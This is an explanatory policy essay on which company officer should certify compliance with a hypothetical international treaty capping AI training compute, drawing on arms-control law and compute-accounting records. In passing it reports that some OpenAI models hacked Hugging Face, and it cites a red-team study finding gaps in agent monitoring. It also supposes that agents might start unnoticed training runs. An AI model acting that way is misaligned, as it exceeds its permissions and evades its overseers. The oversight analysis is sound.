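# Which officer at an AI developer should sign certifications of compliance with an international AI agreement

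## What an AI treaty certification is and who might sign it

An AI treaty certification is a signed statement in which a named officer of an AI developer affirms that the company has kept within an international agreement's limits on AI training. Training is the process by which a developer uses large numbers of computing chips to create or improve an AI model. Governments that agreed to cap training would have to find out what the companies on their territory were doing. One way is to require each company to report its training and to make one person there answer for the report, with a criminal penalty for lying. No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Any argument about who should sign therefore has to rest on how AI developers run and on the similar statements that company officers already sign in arms control, securities, banking, cybersecurity and export law.

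A training run is one use of chips to create or improve a model. The term covers the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behavior that scores well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers write these totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times as many operations as 10^25.

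### Certification, declaration, audit and measurement

American law already defines a certification in its rules on foreign takeovers, under which companies file notices with a government committee. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, a certification is a written statement that the chief executive, or a designee with proper authority, signs under the penalties of the federal false-statement law. Those penalties distinguish it from a pledge.

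A certification is one officer's assurance that a declaration is true and complete. People often confuse it with the declaration, which is the information itself, such as the tons of a chemical that a plant made or the compute used in each training run. In an audit, an outside auditor examines the company's records and systems and gives an opinion, which rests on whatever the company made available. A technical measurement doesn't rely on anyone's statement. For example, a meter records the electricity that a data center draws, or a counter on a chip records the work the chip does.

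A signed certification adds no information to meter readings or audits, but it can cover facts they can't easily establish. A meter measures only the building where it is installed, and an auditor can test only the records provided. Neither can easily show that no other buildings or records exist. An officer can state that none exist, and can go to prison if that statement was a lie. The statement's value depends on whether the officer was in a position to know if it was true.

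### From the treaty to the signature

A treaty binds the states that join it, so a state that has promised to limit training must pass its own law to bind companies. Under that law, an officer of each company signs a certification and files it with the company's declaration at the national authority. This government office collects the declarations and reports to the treaty body, the international organization that oversees the agreement. If a company's figures turn out to be false, the treaty body raises the matter with the state, and only the state can prosecute the officer.

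Unless the treaty specifies who signs, each country could decide for itself. One country might require a developer's chief executive to sign, while another might let a rival developer have a junior lawyer sign.

The United States uses this route for two arms control agreements. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose treaty body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States divides the work of implementing the convention between two departments, though a smaller country might give it to one office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a presidential order made the State Department the US National Authority, while the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for industry. The bureau first issued these rules in December 1999.

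The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 holds the chemicals closest to weapons. A new facility that will make more than 100 grams of them in total must file a certification form with a detailed technical description and a diagram, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and the Bureau's *CWC Schedule 3 Declaration or Report Certification Form* requires production to be declared only above 30 metric tons a year. A plant site declares what it made last year and what it expects to make next year. If plans change, it must declare the extra activity 15 days before starting. The US government passes the production declarations on to the OPCW, but it keeps companies' export and import reports and uses them only to compile a national total.

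The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 711* makes the "owner, operator, or senior management official" of a facility responsible for filing, and any of the three may sign the Schedule 3 form. The signer certifies that they have reviewed the documents and that the information is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The company also names a point of contact for questions, who need not be the signer or the person who filled in the forms. Each plant site needs its own certification, so a large company may have many signers, who can include plant managers of sufficient rank.

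A company official, called the certifying official, vouches for each employee who may submit declarations online. When one of those employees submits a declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the company and the employee as having made every certification, as if the certifying official had signed on paper. The Bureau also tells companies to check periodically that the certifying official's current duties still make that person the right one to act. An AI rule would need a similar check, because executives change jobs often and a signature from someone who has moved to another division provides little assurance.

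The other American example is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civil nuclear programs, see more of a country's nuclear industry. The United States signed its version in 1998, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the Commerce Department issued its rules in 2008. The *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations require companies to report uranium mining, the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment, and some research that involves no nuclear material. This includes privately funded research on enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can yield material for a bomb. A company must describe the project and its aim and identify the building where the work takes place.

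Companies file by January 31. The government removes anything it withholds on national security grounds and combines the rest with information from other agencies. The yearly update goes to the IAEA on May 15, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the IAEA wants something clarified, the bureau writes to the company, which has 15 calendar days to answer. The burden is modest. The bureau's *Report Handbook for Locations* estimated 129 respondents, 3,357 hours of work a year and a total cost of $139,142, or about 26 hours and less than $1,100 per respondent.

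The nuclear forms use the same certification sentence as the chemical form. Form AP-1, which most companies use, requires a company official to sign and certify that the report is accurate and complete. The instructions for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Report Form AP-A*, which is for licensed nuclear sites that the IAEA has selected, add that the official must have authority to certify. Neither form requires that official to be the chief executive.

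### What happens to a signer who lies

Both sets of rules mainly penalize obstruction and failures to keep records or report. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*, a person who willfully fails to keep chemical records or file reports faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and up to a year in prison. For the nuclear reports, eCFR's *Part 785—Enforcement* (2008) sets the limits at $25,000 and five years. Neither set of rules lists signing a false certification as a separate offense.

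| | Chemical weapons rules | Additional Protocol rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the filing | Owner, operator or senior management official | Owner, operator or senior management official |
| Highest civil penalty for willful failure to report | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Longest prison term for the same failure | One year | Five years |
| Separate offense of false certification | None | None |

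A prosecutor might argue that a knowingly false report amounts to a failure to file the required one, but a charge under the general federal false statements law would be surer. Under that law, published by govinfo as *Statements or entries generally*, anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to the government, or uses a false document, can go to prison for up to five years. The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, *False Statements*, gives a maximum fine of at least $250,000 for an individual. The takeover rule cites this crime in its definition of a certification. The chemical Schedule 3 form and Forms AP-1 and AP-A do not mention it, so a plant official could sign for years without seeing a warning about prison. An AI certificate could easily put that warning above the signature line.

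The heaviest penalty that the chemical rules expressly apply to corporate officers is for conduct rather than paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that any officer, director or agent who knowingly takes part in an illegal import of the most tightly controlled chemicals faces up to ten years in prison. Drafters of rules for AI training would have to decide whether to follow that pattern and punish a forbidden training run more severely than the false certificate that hid it. One drawback is that if the run carries ten years and the false certificate carries one, an officer who already knows about an illegal run has little to lose by signing.

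The signer certifies the form only to the best of their knowledge and belief, and a false statement is a crime only if the signer knew it was false. An official whose colleagues have hidden a violation can therefore sign a false certificate honestly and commit no crime. If a company may pick any senior official, one that wants to cheat can choose someone who doesn't know about the violation. This weakness is tolerable in the chemical and nuclear systems because inspectors visit the plants and because a plant's output is hard to hide from its manager. It is much less clear whether the same is true of a training run.

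### Where AI stands in late 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed public draft of a treaty that would limit AI training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, published it in November 2025. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. These limits are deliberately very low by current standards, because the agreement aims to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers can make it safe.

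The draft relies mostly on hardware for verification. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and devices built into the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence gathering, monitoring of power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They cite three verification studies from 2024 and 2025 to support locating, tracking and monitoring chips.

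Company declarations thus enter the scheme as mandatory reporting, one input among several. The countries would not trust one another, so the design lets each check compliance to its own satisfaction. The methods that Scher and colleagues list include staff testimony but not an officer's signature. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, and governments would police that restriction partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

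Interviews and certificates could support each other, though the draft does not make the connection. If an engineer tells an inspector about an unlisted run after an officer has certified that the list is complete, the inspector learns not only about the run but also about a possible crime and whom to question about it. The draft does not say which officer should sign, but domestic legislation offers an example. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made the chief technology officer or someone more senior responsible for an annual compliance statement.

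Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. On September 22, 2026, however, the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for tighter control of the most capable AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the group wants mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. The group also asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

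The last step of the treaty route needs a body that verifies compliance. But the United States and China, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts at the head of its coalition, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Britain's absence may mean less than it seems to, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

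A week later, the American government took a different course. On Tuesday, September 29, technology executives met President Trump at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The meeting produced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary standards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well they follow human intentions, to give the staff who oversee these controls enough power, and to accept independent audits. An independent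 board-level committee is to review internal progress reports on the controls.

Chief executives signed the Joint Commitment, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It is not a certification in the sense used here, because it contains promises about future conduct and no statement of fact that a prosecutor could prove false. It is still useful for a later treaty, because a company that keeps its word will have directors who read written reports on its controls, and any officer asked to certify those controls would want that. The national law needed to connect a treaty to a company's certification is still missing, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation while Congress is at an impasse.

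### A sample certificate

The following sample certificate, written for this discussion and not taken from any treaty or bill, shows what an officer might sign. The officer would sign it once a year, and each statement would cover the whole company.

1. The attached list contains every training run above 10^25 operations, with the compute of each.
2. No model exceeded 10^26 operations, counting all stages of its training.
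3. The company has declared every cluster of AI chips that it owned or rented.
4. The controls that produced these figures work.

The thresholds are placeholders. The limit of 10^26 is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A real treaty might set a higher or lower limit, but the question of who signs would be the same.

The signer cannot check the limit on each model from the list of runs alone. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a different team then applies 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Each run is below 10^26, but the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit. Or suppose a team builds a model in twelve stages of 9 × 10^24 operations each. No stage is large enough to be listed, but together they total 1.08 × 10^26. The signer has to know which runs contributed to each model, and a log of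 chip use may not show that research history.

The information for the statement about clusters comes from different people. Data center staff know the buildings that the company runs, while finance and purchasing staff handle the contracts and invoices for rented chips. A research group with its own budget might rent a cluster without telling the infrastructure team. Unlike the other statements, which are factual, the statement about controls is a judgment, because someone has to test the controls and form a view of whether they work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002, requires a similar statement from chief executives and finance chiefs, who vouch for their companies' accounts and the controls behind them.

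In these respects, the sample certificate differs from the chemical forms, which each cover one plant. A plant manager can vouch for the tonnage at one site without knowing anything about the others. An AI developer has to total its training compute across sites, teams and months, so no site manager could sign alone.

### Four candidates and four tests

Four officers are plausible signers. The chief executive runs the company and answers to its board of directors. The board chair leads the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief compute officer, a term used here for whichever executive runs the chips and data centers, works most closely with the hardware. A treaty compliance officer would be a new role, mainly responsible for checking and reporting whether the company follows the agreement.

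Each candidate faces four tests. One is knowledge, meaning whether the officer knows that the four statements are true, or can find out without depending entirely on people who might have reasons to mislead. A senior executive may lack this knowledge even after staff send a warning, because the warning may go no further than the executive's inbox. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before some of those models hacked another company, Hugging Face.

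An officer has control if they can prevent a violation, either by stopping a training run or by changing the compute allocation, which sets who may use which chips and for how long. An officer without control can refuse to sign after discovering a breach, but by then the model already exists. An officer has independence if they are free to refuse to sign. Someone whose bonus depends on the next model, or whose boss wants the certificate quickly, may sign despite their doubts.

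Exposure to punishment is whether the signer faces a real threat of prosecution. The courts must be able to reach the officer, and a prosecutor must be able to prove what the officer knew. The officer's importance inside the company also matters, because the people who ordered an illegal run may be willing to let a signer go to prison if that person is junior enough to replace.

An officer who does well on one test may do poorly on another. The chief compute officer works closely with the chips and so knows how they are used, but may have helped plan the run in question. The chief executive has the most power to stop a run and a great deal to lose from a conviction, but may know about individual runs only from summaries. If a summary leaves out a run, the chief executive can honestly plead ignorance of it as a defense.

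## Who knows which training runs took place

Whether that defense succeeds depends on why the chief executive did not know. Officers have direct knowledge of a training run if they took part in it or read the original records, and knowledge through reports if someone told them about it, for example in a summary or a meeting. They are negligently ignorant if they would have found out by taking reasonable care, and willfully blind if they suspected the truth and took steps to avoid learning it.

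### What a penalty for lying reaches

The federal false statements law requires a knowing lie. A signer who certifies a list of training runs as complete therefore commits the crime if they know of an unlisted run, whether they saw it in the records or read about it in a colleague's email and believed it. A signer who doesn't know of the run because they carelessly failed to ask for the figures does not commit the crime.

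The leading American case on willful blindness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a deep fryer designed by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check for patents, without mentioning that it had copied the design. The attorney missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer, and Pentalpha began selling its copy to an American company. The Court could think of no motive for Pentalpha's silence except to be able to claim ignorance later.

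The Court held that willfully blind defendants must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, is not enough, and neither is negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have. A chief executive who never wondered whether a team had broken the limit would therefore not be willfully blind. One who strongly suspected it, and asked a law firm for a compliance opinion without mentioning that team, would be in much the same position as Pentalpha.

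This was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. It found that every federal appeals court had accepted the doctrine, except possibly the one for the District of Columbia. That exception could matter if companies file their certificates in Washington. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had apparently endorsed the doctrine for criminal cases without hearing from defense lawyers. But he also noted that facts that show blindness often let a jury infer actual knowledge. An email in which an executive tells staff to stop sending lists of training runs would therefore help a prosecutor whether or not willful blindness counts as knowledge.

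An older U.S. Supreme Court case, *Spurr v. United States* (1899), is closer to certification. The law forbade bank officers from willfully certifying a check when the account lacked the money. The Court held that an officer who certified such a check broke the law if he purposely stayed ignorant of the balance. The passage that Kennedy quotes from *Spurr* also covers an officer who is "grossly indifferent to his duty" to find out. Kennedy treats it as a rule about inferring bad intent, so its reach is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a signer with a legal duty to check runs a greater risk by not checking.

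Drafters could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the signer to certify the checks as well as the result, much as the chemical weapons form does with the review of documents. If an AI certificate stated that the signer had compared the list of runs with the chip records, a signer who skipped the comparison would be lying about something they knew directly.

### The records of a run

Staff who want to use a shared cluster submit a job to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs, assigns chips to them and logs each one. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) lists the fields in the log of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, including each job's identification number, start and end times, number of chips, and the product of chips and seconds. Adding up those products and converting seconds to hours gives the total chip-hours, where one chip-hour is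 one chip in use for one hour.

Infrastructure staff run the scheduler, so they normally hold this log. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster where the scheduler's accounting database is the authoritative record of job history and the software that manages the rest of the system keeps no duplicate. If a developer works the same way, the engineers who administer that database control the main evidence that a run took place. A treaty rule would need to specify how long they must keep the records and who else holds a copy.

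The log contains little about what a job was for. *OmniPilot* (2026) aimed to use the records of 500,000 jobs to advise people on running language models. The database covered every user and recorded how heavily each job used the chips and how it ended, but not which model it ran. The study could link only 903 jobs to vLLM, a common program for running language models. It excluded users' job scripts, which would have shown more, to protect privacy. A developer's infrastructure team could read its colleagues' scripts, so how much it knows about a job's purpose depends partly on company policy.

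*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Meta clusters with 24,000 chips between them. Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one. No job could last more than seven days, so a run of several weeks appeared in the log as several jobs, which someone had to recognize as one run. Meta's engineers also wanted to know how much of the chips' time went to productive training. They had no reliable way to measure the lost time at scale, so they used values they had encountered "anecdotally in collaborating with various research teams".

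Research staff keep a different record, in software called an experiment tracker. They log each experiment's settings, data and results, and usually the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from which it started. A researcher can follow the checkpoints backward to work out which runs contributed to a finished model. The history will have gaps if a team forgot to use the tracker or copied a checkpoint without noting its origin.

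Finance staff hold cloud invoices, which can reveal rented chips that the company's own scheduler does not manage. The invoices show the supplier, the period and the amount billed. A company may pay for reserved chips even if nobody uses them, so an invoice shows how much training was possible but not how much took place.

None of these sources is complete on its own. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) combined scheduler logs, training software output and minute-by-minute hardware readings to study 96,260 jobs over 75 days. A signer's staff would have to do similar work for every cluster, and then add the history of each model.

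### From chip-hours to training compute

The standard estimate of training compute multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the training achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the calculation is:

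10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

That run belongs on the sample certificate's list, which starts at 10^25 operations. On a cluster with Meta's seven-day cap, however, it would be split into at least 13 jobs of at most about 2.4 × 10^24 operations each, so every entry in the scheduler log would be below the threshold.

Infrastructure staff can supply the number of chips and how many seconds they ran. They may need help with the peak speed, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and research staff choose the format. Utilization is even harder to supply. Kokolis and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it depends on the model and is difficult to apply across a whole cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilization for a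 given workload as an open research problem.

Small errors matter near a threshold. If the same 10,000 chips run for 30 days, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization and 0.91 × 10^25 at 35%, so the company would have to list the run in the first case but not in the second. The treaty would also have to say whether repeated operations count, because after a crash a job returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

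Research staff can estimate the total another way. For ordinary language models, a common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 chips whose operators planned for further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. By this rule, that training would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. This is far below the sample certificate's thresholds, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require approval for it. If the research and infrastructure teams' estimates differ widely, a signer has good reason to ask why.

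Chip-hours are more useful for showing that no training run is missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and outsiders check it, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

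In a worked example, a developer with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8% of the total, and a run of 10^25 takes 0.8%. To be sure from chip-hours alone that the list omits no run of even the smaller size, the signer would have to account for more than 99% of the total. About 15% to 17% of the capacity of Meta's clusters went unused, so a signer would also want evidence, such as power readings, that chips logged as idle were idle.

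### Cases that strain the records

Most jobs on a research cluster are small. Konishi and colleagues report that a few large jobs took most of the chip time on the Japanese cluster, which only one language-model project used. A signer there could learn most of what happened by examining the largest jobs. This approach would have failed at Meta, where jobs using about 4,000 chips took only 12% of the capacity.

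Kokolis and colleagues count 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours over 11 months. If the chips in those clusters, which can perform roughly 3 × 10^14 operations a second, ran at 40% utilization, they performed about 6.5 × 10^25 operations. That total could include six training runs above 10^25 operations or none, depending on which jobs belonged to the same model. Someone would also have to decide whether a discarded experiment counts toward the model it helped to improve, and only research staff would know that the two were connected.

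Reinforcement learning after the main training raises a similar problem. The model makes many attempts at each task, and in the scheduler log these may look like ordinary use of a finished model. An engineer who counts only jobs labeled as training will get too low a total. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first long stage of training and say that agreements may later need to cover what follows it.

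Other internal systems may also miss this stage. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents for misbehavior did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research began testing it in July 2026. That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system monitored how models behave, so OpenAI's infrastructure staff may still have had complete records of the chips. But an officer who assumed that "monitoring" covered every kind of training would have been wrong.

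Generating synthetic data, meaning training data that another model wrote, takes compute that may not be recorded as part of the new model's training. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating data and 8 × 10^25 training a new model on it. The new model is within the 10^26 limit if only its own training counts, but over it if generating the data counts too. Infrastructure staff would see a large data-generation job, perhaps months before the training run and under another team's name. The researchers who chose the training data would know which model was trained on it. If the developer bought the data from another company, its own records would not include the chip-hours used to generate it.

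AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, may start a training run that no human knows about directly. Meta's users submitted jobs through short scripts, which an agent can also run. If the agent works through an employee's account, the job will be logged under the name of an employee who may never have looked at it. If that job takes a model over the limit and nobody notices, the certificate will be false even though no one lied. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a named employee to review each large job that an agent proposes.

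### Who could vouch for each statement

| Statement in the sample certificate | Who could know it directly | Who would usually know it only through reports |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every run above 10^25 operations | Research leads for their own runs; infrastructure staff for the chip-hours | Chief executive, board chair; chief compute officer for which jobs form one run |
| No model exceeded 10^26 operations | Research leads who know the model's whole history and have its chip-hours | Chief executive, board chair, chief compute officer |
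| The company has declared every cluster | Infrastructure staff for its own clusters; finance staff for rented ones | Chief executive, board chair, research leads |
| The controls work | The people who tested them | All four candidates, unless they took part in the tests |

A treaty compliance officer would at first rely on reports for all four statements. With access to the logs, trackers and invoices, the officer could gain direct knowledge of much of their contents. Any executive could in principle do the same, but few would have time to study thousands of jobs a day. The task is harder when a model is trained across two clusters, because each cluster's staff may hold only part of the record.

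The statement about clusters is the hardest to know directly, because it claims that something does not exist. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared uses of chips and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks. For the search, they rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, but warn that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A finance chief who has searched every invoice can be confident about what the company paid for, but much less confident about chips that a partner lent it for free.

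Gaining direct knowledge of the controls takes expert work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the July test, in which two specialists spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and wrote a 61-page report on one monitoring system. The sample certificate covers at least three sets of controls, on chips, model histories and rented clusters. An officer with another full-time job could read the test reports and question the testers, but could hardly do the testing.

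## Who decides how the chips are used

An officer who learns of a forbidden run can report it, but preventing it requires the power to fund, assign, start and stop computing work. People in different departments often hold these powers. A finance chief who refuses to pay for a cluster prevents every run that would have used it. A research head decides which projects get chips. Engineers start a run by submitting a job, and a manager or cluster administrator can stop the run by canceling that job.

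### Control, knowledge and custody

An officer can control how the chips are used without knowing the details, as when a chief executive sees only summaries. An auditor who reads every log may know each model's total compute but have no authority to cancel a job.

Having physical custody of the chips is different from deciding how they are used. A technician in a data center can cut the power to a rack of chips, and may have to if it overheats, but has no say in how long a model trains. Scheduler administrators can cancel any job in seconds, but would normally wait for an instruction from someone senior. A law that punished whoever was able to stop a run would reach these administrators before their bosses, so it should refer to authority rather than technical access.

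The four powers also take effect at different speeds. At the chip speed and utilization in the earlier example, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A new model trained on all of them would reach the sample certificate's limit of 10^26 operations in 29 days, and a model already at 9 × 10^25 would cross it in less than three. Refusing to fund a cluster works only before the company has committed to it. After that, someone must be able to stop a job the same day.

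### How OpenAI divides its compute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described three levels of decisions about the company's chips in a 2025 interview reported by Business Insider. Senior leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, divided the chips between research and products. The heads of research divided the research share among projects. A small team reassigned chips day by day as some projects wound down and others needed more.

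According to *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the research heads were Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer. In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen (2025) said that every one to two months the two went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one, and ranked them. The research staff of about 500 learned from the ranking what mattered most, partly through the compute that each project received. Chen said the hardest decisions were to tell a team that the company couldn't fund its project.

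This is first-hand evidence that research executives, rather than the people who ran the data centers, decided what the research chips were for. But the review was too infrequent to enforce a limit by itself, because in the 60 days between two reviews, 100,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit on the sample certificate. The small team that moved chips every day was better placed to stop a run in time, if it had the authority to refuse a research head's request.

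Chen also said that more compute went to exploratory research than to training the models themselves, so an officer who controlled only the flagship training runs would have controlled less than half of the research share. Chen agreed with the interviewer that people did everything they could to get chips, and mentioned their "backroom deals". If teams can trade chips informally, the projects that actually run may not match the official ranking.

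Brockman's own role was mainly to obtain the chips. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) describes him as the leader of an infrastructure program to which OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion. He had also set up a group called Scaling, which combined engineers from research and products. Its job was to ensure that OpenAI had the computing power to train and run its models, and made full use of it.

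Simo went on medical leave in the spring of 2026 and stepped down in July, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary that draws on reporting by The Verge. Brockman took over products and later most of the commercial operation, and by August he reported only to Altman. If OpenAI still divided its chips as Brockman had described, one of the leaders who made the first division had stepped down, and Brockman now represented the products that needed a share.

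OpenAI's infrastructure leadership changed even more. Chris Malone, the head of data centers, left in August 2026 after 17 months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI had already divided his duties among three people. Uday Ruddarraju led the data center team, Brent Mayo ran construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov led engineering. Malone had also begun reporting to Sachin Katti, a vice president, instead of Brockman.

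By then OpenAI had appointed a chief technology officer for compute, whom it declined to name. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, identifies the officer as Ruddarraju, who took the post in July. In October Ruddarraju took over compute and infrastructure from Katti, who was to leave the role within weeks and stay on as an adviser. The managers under Katti kept their jobs.

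If the sample certificate had covered 2026 and OpenAI's compute chief had to sign it in January 2027, Ruddarraju would have held the combined post for less than three months of 2026. The managers who stayed could supply the records, but Ruddarraju could not have used the powers of that post to stop a run in April, for example.

Even a compute chief who served the whole year might lack the power to decide how the chips are used. Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that the new post would require more time on commercial work, which at OpenAI includes very large deals with suppliers. None of the reports on the reorganizations mentions a change in how the research heads rank projects. Most likely, the compute chief determines how many chips OpenAI has and keeps them running, while research and product leaders decide what to do with them.

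### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic divides the work differently, among three officers. Press reports call Tom Brown, one of its founders, chief compute officer. But when Anthropic announced that Rahul Patil was joining as chief technology officer, it said he would oversee areas including compute and infrastructure. In the same announcement, it said that Sam McCandlish, another founder, would become chief architect, continue to lead pretraining (the long first stage of training), and take on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. These descriptions suggest that McCandlish was closest to the decision to start or stop a large training run, although "compute" appears in the other two officers' titles or duties.

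Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has helped decide where the company's chips come from. When Rao arrived in 2024, Anthropic had a cloud agreement with Google. The Information reports that Rao began pushing for deals with several chip makers and cloud companies. Such deals limit how much training the company can do, but they don't determine which model gets the chips.

Spending on computing capacity is large enough to involve the board. Anthropic's commitments to pay for future capacity total $542 billion to $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. The directors could refuse to fund a new data center, but a board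 that meets every few weeks or months would struggle to stop a run that takes three days to cross the limit.

Google and Meta own data centers on a scale that OpenAI and Anthropic are only beginning to approach. In December 2025 Google made Amin Vahdat its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting to chief executive Sundar Pichai. In January 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Compute, an organization led by Santosh Janardhan, who would run the data centers, network and in-house chip program, and Daniel Gross, who would plan future capacity and handle suppliers. These roles are mostly about building and supplying computing capacity, and the appointments don't establish who decides when two teams want the same chips. At both companies that dispute can go up to the chief executive, who also runs businesses such as advertising that need chips of their own.

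A law that required "the officer in charge of compute" to sign would therefore select people with different powers at different companies. At OpenAI, the signer would be Ruddarraju. At Anthropic it could be Brown or Patil, and at Meta it could be either of two people who each hold a separate half of the job.

### Rented chips

A developer that rents chips shares control of them with the supplier. The supplier owns the chips and keeps them running, while the developer chooses the jobs. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also has deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, according to Forlini. Anthropic has written its own software to assign work to the different suppliers' chips.

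| Power | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Signs the contract and pays | Sets the price and may decline to renew |
| Assign | Chooses which team and model gets the rented chips | Chooses which customer gets the chips |
| Start | Submits the job | Makes the chips available |
| Stop | Cancels one job | Cuts off a cluster or ends the contract |

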